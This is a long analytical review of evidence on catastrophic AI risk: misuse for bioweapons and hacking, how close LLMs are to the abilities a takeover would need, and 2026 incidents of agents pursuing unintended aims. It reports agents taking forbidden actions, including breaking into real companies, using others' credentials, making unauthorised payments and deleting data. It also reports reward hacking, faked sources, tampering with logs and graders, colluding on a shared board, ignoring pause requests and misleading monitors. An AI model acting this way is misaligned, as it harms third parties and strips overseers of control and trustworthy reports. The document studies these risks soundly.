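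In 2025, developers strengthened their safeguards without waiting for better evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it turned on stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could do this, though it did not claim to have shown that it could. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards for similar reasons.

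Ho and Berg examined the evidence behind such decisions and found much of it impossible to check. In one Anthropic trial, the group with only internet access scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that baseline. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg still judged the decision largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had the evidence to dismiss it. The evidence from 2025 was enough to justify precautions if a developer must show that a model is safe before selling it without special protections, but not if critics must first show that the model makes an attack more likely to succeed.

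### From a good answer to a completed attack

Even a novice who had completed every task in the Active Site trial would have been far from able to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would also have to obtain a dangerous organism, produce enough of it, keep it stable and release it effectively, all without attracting attention. According to Hindustan Times, no published experiment has shown that AI can help people make a real pathogen, or sustain production for long enough to make a weapon at scale.

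Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the chances of meeting each of these requirements multiply. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. Perfect help with one step would only double that chance.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring if a model helps a little with every step. If it raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold increase that matches the central estimate from the Active Site trial, the chance of completing all seven steps would rise from about 0.8% to about 8%. This is only an illustration. The trial's estimate was very uncertain, it came from basic laboratory tasks, and the LLM group did not complete the core sequence more often. Real attackers can also repeat a failed step, which improves their chances with or without AI. But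 the example shows that a long chain of difficult steps is much less of a safeguard against a general assistant that is useful throughout than against a model that helps only with planning.

### Breaking into computers

In cybersecurity the gap between a test and a real attack is smaller, because hacking is done on computers and a model connected to the right software can do all of it. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. The same year, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests, so their abilities extend beyond simulated targets.

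Developers can try to remove such abilities, with limited success. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. A likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on skills such as programming and finding errors, which a model can learn from harmless material. If so, developers cannot make a general-purpose model bad at hacking without making it worse at much of what customers pay for.

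LLMs have also begun to find weaknesses that people did not know about. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. They say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks. Finding weaknesses helps defenders, who can then replace the weak methods. But replacing them takes time, and an attacker who found the same weakness first would have no reason to disclose it.

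The evidence for LLMs' ability is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, but the route from that ability to mass death is less clear. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* judges that even the most damaging cyberattacks would come nowhere near causing human extinction, and that the more serious danger is what attackers might gain, such as information about a bioweapon or access to nuclear arsenals. Without causing extinction, an attack could still kill many people by shutting down power, water and hospitals for a long time, but it would have to overcome backups, repair crews and manual controls as well as software.

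### Are specialised biological models more dangerous?

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities. Biologists already use such models, called biological design tools, which learn from proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text and propose new molecules or genomes. If these tools are the main danger, LLMs are the wrong place to start reducing catastrophic risk.

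In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that LLMs mainly threaten to help more people do what only experts could do before, while biological design tools mainly threaten to help people who are already capable make something worse than any known pathogen. Policies against one risk may do little about the other. A skilled team could still use its own design tool if chatbots refused dangerous questions, and a chatbot could still explain how to grow a known virus if design tools were restricted.

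The clearest evidence on how severe the harm could be comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, where researchers used two models trained on genomes to design complete viruses. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and designing a human pathogen to be more deadly or contagious would be a different problem. But the work showed that a model can design a whole working genome. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to show that dangerous orders could slip past the checks of companies that make DNA. The team did not make any of the sequences, partly because doing so might have looked like weapons development, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

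Design tools are difficult for amateurs to use, and LLMs may matter most in helping with this. An LLM agent can write the necessary code, run a specialised tool and interpret its output. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that need both biology and programming. The leading models already match or exceed human experts, though few experts took part in the comparison. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 78% on one of the design tasks with LLMs and 17% without. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that connecting a model to tools can produce assistance the model alone would refuse to give.

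Agents are much less reliable when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each for the next experiment. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn from what the laboratory actually decided. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The decisions were unrelated to weapons, but a novice making a pathogen would face many of the same kind and might not be able to supply the hints.

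The objection therefore holds for expert groups and governments, which can run design tools without a chatbot. It is much weaker for everyone else, because an LLM is the most likely way for a non-expert to get any use out of a design tool. The distinction between models that widen access and tools that raise the ceiling of harm is also becoming less clear. In cryptography, general-purpose models have found new weaknesses themselves, which is the kind of contribution Sandbrink expected from specialised tools in biology.

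### How far misuse supports starting with LLMs

The risk of misuse is a solid but limited reason to start with LLMs, and it holds whatever kind of AI comes later. LLMs are commercially available, more than one developer has admitted that it cannot rule out its models giving serious help with weapons, and a pandemic could kill so many people that even a small increase in its probability matters. That is enough to justify testing the strongest LLMs for dangerous abilities before release and restricting the most dangerous kinds of help.

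The evidence is not enough to show that LLMs have already put mass murder within an amateur's reach. The best laboratory trial found no significant increase in completed work, and experts with newer models still produced plans that would fail. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm and for more realistic tests, instead of requirements based on weak tests. The laboratory trial partly met that request. But four new frontier models came out in the six months between the end of the trial and its publication, so a government that waits for a clear result will get one only for models that people no longer use.

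The risk of misuse also doesn't justify working only on LLMs. A biological attacker needs materials as well as advice, and checks on DNA orders work against people whether they use a chatbot, a design tool or neither. The United States recently imposed new rules on such orders, as Homeland Security Newswire notes. If the only aim were to prevent biological attacks, the case for starting with those checks, better disease surveillance or faster vaccines would be as good as the case for starting with LLMs. For someone worried about several kinds of attack, the case for starting with LLMs is stronger, because the same few models could assist with all of them.

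## How close are language models to the abilities a takeover would need?

A person who misuses a language model supplies the motive and most of the plan, but in a takeover AI systems would have to supply both and keep going while people tried to stop them. In 2024 Baum compared the LLMs of the day with the abilities that earlier writers thought a takeover would need, and concluded that the models fell well short. Much of the evidence concerned GPT-4 and is now out of date, but the list of abilities is still useful for organising later findings.

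### Baum's formula

Baum writes the risk as a product of two probabilities:

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk that a particular AI system, or group of systems, causes a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on six abilities, C1 to C6. P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if the system is able to cause one, which depends on C7, whether the system has dangerous goals. A goal is dangerous here if pursuing it would lead the system to take control of the world and use that control disastrously. The disaster could be a side effect of some other aim.

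As an illustration, a system with a 2% chance of being able to take over, and a 50% chance of doing so catastrophically if it could, would pose a 1% risk of catastrophic takeover. Baum gives no such figures, because the theory of AI takeover is too uncertain to support them. Even without figures, a system that cannot take over poses no risk of this kind, however bad its goals are, so weak abilities protect people even if nobody knows what goals a model is pursuing.

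Baum does not specify how the six abilities combine to give P_T. A system might need all of them, or a few might be enough. The six come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes them as what one system would need for a rapid takeover. They fit a gradual takeover less well. In Baum's reading, Critch's account of a gradual takeover relies mainly on planning, language and economic usefulness, while self-improvement matters most in a rapid one.

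| Ability | Use in a takeover | Baum's finding in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Improving its own intelligence | Gaining computing power, making copies of itself, rewriting its code | Models improved themselves in a few narrow subjects, while people and large budgets drove progress | Models greatly speed up research at leading companies, but people still have most of the main ideas |
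| C2. Strategy | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | A major weakness, even in simple tests | Models often finish well-defined software tasks that take a person many hours, but their judgement in open-ended work is poor |
| C3. Social manipulation | Getting people and institutions to help, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, shown by anecdotes and games | Models change political opinions in large experiments, with little evidence about people who are on their guard |
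| C4. Hacking | Escaping restrictions, seizing computers and information | Useful tools for human hackers | Models have broken into real systems by themselves |
| C5. Technology research | Inventing technologies that give power over people | Unreliable assistants to human scientists | Models produce major results in mathematics, but laboratory science still depends on people |
| C6. Economic productivity | Earning money, or making human workers unnecessary | Substantial promise, but doubtful business models | The best model matches professionals on about two-fifths of a set of freelance projects |

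### Strategy and long tasks

Baum called strategy arguably the most important ability, and LLMs did worst at it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense when its words are reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. Even with a hint about which grammatical pattern to use, GPT-4 produced "We need both to survive", which makes no sense in reverse. Because it could not plan a five-word sentence, it seemed unlikely to be able to outmanoeuvre governments.

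The best-known evidence of improvement is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes on tasks at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them. It runs each agent on each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

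A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

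The time horizon has lengthened very quickly. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other activities, including computer use and driving. The data were rougher, but METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points.

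METR then began to run out of difficult tasks. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. The test is therefore of little use for judging the stronger models companies have released since.

Reliability is a bigger problem for conclusions about takeover. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's time horizon was four hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success is no evidence of dependable performance. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. An AI system looking for a flaw in a program can try a thousand times, whereas one trying to avoid notice may get only one attempt.

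METR's tasks also lack an opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of scarce resources, and very few penalise mistakes. Baum defines strategy as planning towards distant goals in complex settings, even against intelligent opposition. The time horizon measures persistence and technical skill, which a strategist may need, but not the ability to outwit an opponent.

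Witkin is too harsh in concluding that people can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will transform or endanger the world. In 2024 there was good reason to doubt that LLMs could keep even a short plan coherent. An agent that can repair a long program in which each fix exposes a new fault has clearly overcome that limitation.

Language models look less capable in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So OpenAI's newest agents failed at about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are far shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for a model released eight months earlier.

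The two measures are not strictly comparable, because METR times people who are new to the material, and they take longer than staff who know it well. But most of the difference probably comes from how messy real work is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that the famous graphs badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Naam is right about the level of ability, but whether the gap is widening depends on the standard of success. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. However, the rate of unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

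Agents also still need direction. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with planning experiments and with research judgement, and sometimes hand in work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction. Baum's finding about strategy no longer holds for short, well-defined problems, but it still applies to some extent to long projects in which somebody must decide what is worth doing.

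### Persuading people and breaking into computers

In 2024 the evidence on manipulation was mostly anecdotes and games. In the most famous anecdote, GPT-4 was trying to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it replied that it was a person with impaired vision. In a game where one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at avoiding suspicion.

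In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science*, in which 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which method to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The most effective method was to pack the conversation with information. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

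Francesco Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people in debates involving 900 participants. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in about 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as a person.

These results give much stronger support to Baum's favourable assessment of LLMs' persuasive ability. They are weaker evidence about takeover, because participants only had to say that they had changed their minds after a short exchange. A system trying to seize power would need people to act for it, perhaps by handing over a password or ignoring an alarm, and to keep doing so while colleagues told them to stop. However, persuading one employee with the right access might be enough, and Baum's definition of manipulation covers trade, distraction and coercion as well as argument. For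 example, an AI system with money could hire people who never learned who they were working for.

Baum's finding on hacking is the most outdated. In 2024 Baum saw a large gap between LLMs as tools for human hackers and systems that could carry out attacks by themselves. The break-ins during tests in 2026 show that much of that gap has closed. In July of that year OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

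A takeover would require more than breaking in. An escaped system would need somewhere to run, and it would have to stay there after people started looking for it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. Keeping such a group running despite a determined search would require considerably more ability.

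### Inventing things and earning money

Baum's example of AI's weakness in science was Galactica, an LLM that Meta trained on research papers and withdrew after three days because it kept making up science. Baum distinguished tools that help human scientists from systems that could lead the development of new technologies. LLMs were in the first group, so they lacked an ability that a takeover would need.

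In 2025, OpenAI still described GPT-5 as an assistant that needed expert oversight. It chose its case studies to show where the model was useful, and warned that GPT-5 could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) quoted its vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, on the growing use of AI as a "scientific collaborator". OpenAI was describing a product it sells, but some of its optimism proved justified when AI systems later settled famous open problems in mathematics.

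Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because it requires no equipment and a computer can often check the answer. New surveillance systems or weapons need parts, factories and repeated physical tests. Reilly and colleagues found that AI agents are also still poor at choosing the next experiment. But the most useful new technology for an AI system seeking power might be software, such as better hacking tools or a better AI, in which case slow progress in laboratories would offer little protection.

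The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the most direct tests of economic productivity. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

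That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can do exercises but not real work. But the best model still failed on most of the projects. Freelance projects also suit AI agents better than most jobs do, because the client has already decided what is needed and written it in a brief.

Baum also doubted that LLM companies could support themselves financially, since they were running at large losses. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Revenue growth doesn't show that the companies are profitable, and the money belongs to them rather than to their models. These caveats matter little for a gradual takeover, in which people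 hand over control because doing so makes them money.

A gradual takeover would also need machines that could keep an economy running without people. LLMs can write the control software for a power station, but people still have to repair the cables, because LLM-controlled robots struggle to grasp objects. Until robots improve a great deal, AI systems that got rid of people would soon lose their electricity.

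### Do LLMs already do most of the research on LLMs?

When Baum wrote, researchers had used LLMs to generate practice material for LLMs, including a million programming puzzles with solutions. This improved the models in narrow subjects. Baum said it would be "a much bigger concern" if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on LLMs, but at the time people and huge investments in computing were responsible for progress. Whether LLMs now do most of that research depends on how one measures their share of the work.

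By mid-August 2026, AI agents were working more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation, which used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agents' time for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day.

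An hour of an agent's time is worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, though, because it includes failed attempts and much of it goes on routine chores. Without help, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch a run and 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

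Language models are still well behind people in contributing research ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. The researchers were relying on memory and may overrate their own part, but their accounts are consistent with OpenAI's usage data, in which high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

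A third measure is how much AI speeds up research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, but it was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup.

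According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase in the speed of research. If the pace doubled, half of current progress is extra, and 80% of that half is 40% of the total. If the pace tripled, two-thirds is extra, and AI's share of the total is 53%. These figures are rough because AI was already contributing something before October 2025 and because people and models work on the same problems. By this measure, LLMs were probably not yet doing most of the research at Anthropic, but METR's range of uncertainty includes the possibility that they were.

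The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher estimate from Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model, who rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Informal polls are easy to doubt, but sincere answers could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and hold back progress.

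METR has also tested whether agents can improve the training of language models by themselves. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster respectively, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. Stronger models have since come out, and anyone would find further gains difficult after so many improvements. The result still fits the impression of people inside the companies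 that LLMs are better at assisting than at inventing.

Outsiders cannot check METR's most important conclusions about Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions.

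There is also some reason to think AI's help did not start the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR, too, thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said that its models had not reached that line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the line.

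Future progress depends on whether each model speeds up work on its successor by more than the last one did. Baum thought shortages might slow progress, and cited a projection that high-quality text would run out by 2026. METR saw no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or algorithmic progress would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these limits several times as it received more information, and was not confident in its assessment. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away.

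Baum's condition is therefore not clearly met, but it could be within a year or two. Meeting it would not give an LLM the full ability that Baum calls C1. People choose the projects that the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic work on, and control the chips they use. A model that can design its successor on request might not be able to obtain a data centre and train one in secret. Automated research would still shorten the time people have to test one model before it helps to build the next.

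### What the comparison cannot show

Baum warns that the six abilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. Nobody has observed a takeover, so the list rests on theory. A gradual takeover might involve no hacking if people willingly gave AI systems control. A rapid one might require an ability not on the list, such as coordinating thousands of copies or operating physical equipment without human help. A system might also work around a weakness in some of the six.

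It is also misleading to treat the best scores on each test as if one system had earned them all, because the models that argued about politics were not the ones that broke into companies. A takeover would need all of these abilities to be available at the right moment, in one system or in several that cooperate.

Benchmark results can overstate what a model would achieve against real opposition. People who discover an intruder can change passwords, disconnect machines, call for help and use AI themselves. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when a person judges the work as a whole than when an automatic check does. Tests can also understate ability, because companies have stronger models than those they sell and can use much more computing power on a problem than an outside tester can. Baum adds that a model might deliberately hide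 what it can do, which is one reason not to set P_T at zero even for 2024 models.

The abilities also affect one another. A system good at persuasion can trick an employee into revealing a password, which makes it a better hacker. Money from honest work can buy computing power, which can improve every other ability. Moderate strength in several areas could therefore be more dangerous than any single score suggests. But bad planning could also waste excellent hacking and persuasion, making a system less dangerous than its scores in those areas suggest.

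In 2024, Baum judged the probability of LLMs being able to take over to be "low—perhaps very low". It is certainly higher now, because models have improved on every item in the list and can already hack without human help. The best remaining reason to think it is still low is that LLMs need people to choose their goals and correct their course on long projects. Baum found it difficult to imagine a takeover by a system without considerable strategic ability, so better strategy would be more alarming than a similar improvement in persuasion or paid work.

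## Do language models pursue aims their makers did not intend?

A system able to take over the world would be harmless if it never tried, which is why Baum's formula counts dangerous goals separately from ability. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

A model can go against its makers by using forbidden means to finish the task they gave it, or by pursuing something nobody asked for. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns forbidden means. It comes from settings that range from routine research to scenarios that testers wrote to tempt the model. The more natural settings are a better guide to how models behave when nobody is provoking them.

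### Misbehaviour on ordinary tasks

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Eighteen cases come from its own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened during real use.

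In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In five, its deception could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, and it cannot rule out much worse cases that the companies missed or did not report.

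By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own, most of them from May or June. Several began with an ordinary request. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model asked to find some earnings figures. The model used other people's access keys without permission, still failed to get the figures, then made them up and attributed them to the source the user had requested. In another case, a user wanted a source for an answer about the sizes of lakes. The model uploaded its own file to the web to cite as the source, and did not tell the user.

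*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports more serious cases. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. Another made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models questioned whether they should go ahead in their chain of thought, the reasoning that such models write out before they act. The second then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both models raised the right objection before carrying on, so ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for what they did.

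Forlini quotes a simpler explanation from Bengio. When a scoring program fails to detect cheating during training, it rewards the answer, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the scorer was an AI model, and it marked some of the cheating answers wrong and others right. If Bengio is correct, these models learned to cheat from unreliable scoring and have no secret plan.

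OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked access to the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. One weakness is that AI models do much of the grading. On 6 October, one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

OpenAI's reports show that models misbehave on ordinary work, even when no one is trying to provoke it. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often models misbehave.

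### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

The most harmful incidents of 2026, in which models broke into real companies, began with instructions to hack something. That makes them a poorer guide to everyday behaviour than a case in which a model was asked for earnings figures.

In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four such incidents. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

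Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after trying and failing to abandon the exercise.

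Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and re-ran the model from points in the original record. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

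Anthropic named two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seems, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from the moment it had backed away, it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time.

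Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but Anthropic began the search by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

The assessment shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor looking for bad behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors, also a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

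### Agents that took up one another's aims

Each of Anthropic's models acted alone, but in July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents worked together when OpenAI had intended them to work independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test improvised a message board and shared ways of reaching the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

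In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents took part in the test over a week. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

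This effort gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the correct answer through cheating but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The test was also part of the cause, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

Agents spread aims as well as information through the message board. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

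This incident comes closest of any in 2026 to what takeover theorists fear. Nobody had given these agents the aim of gaining access, which is useful for almost any purpose. But the agents were divided. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

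OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents are supposed to cooperate. It also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

OpenAI reports that models can become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on this test when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Both may be right, because the reduction is reassuring about the products people buy, but the agents in this incident were running inside OpenAI without those protections. Companies often test their strongest models under such conditions before anyone outside can use them.

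### How often do models cheat?

Standard tests can estimate how often models misbehave, which a list of incidents cannot. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that tested leading agents in 25 scenarios. The company measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task.

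OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% of cases, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Since some language models rarely cheat, frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of the technology. How developers train a model probably makes a great deal of difference.

Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did 1,000 tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. But this assumes that Gray Swan's scenarios resemble the agent's real work, and 25 scenarios are a small sample of what people ask agents to do.

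Gray Swan also measured how easily an attacker can give a model a new aim by hiding instructions in material that it reads. The ranking was very different from the one for cheating. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the most resistant models. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against it, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against an Nvidia model. A model that rarely cheats may therefore still follow an attacker's instructions.

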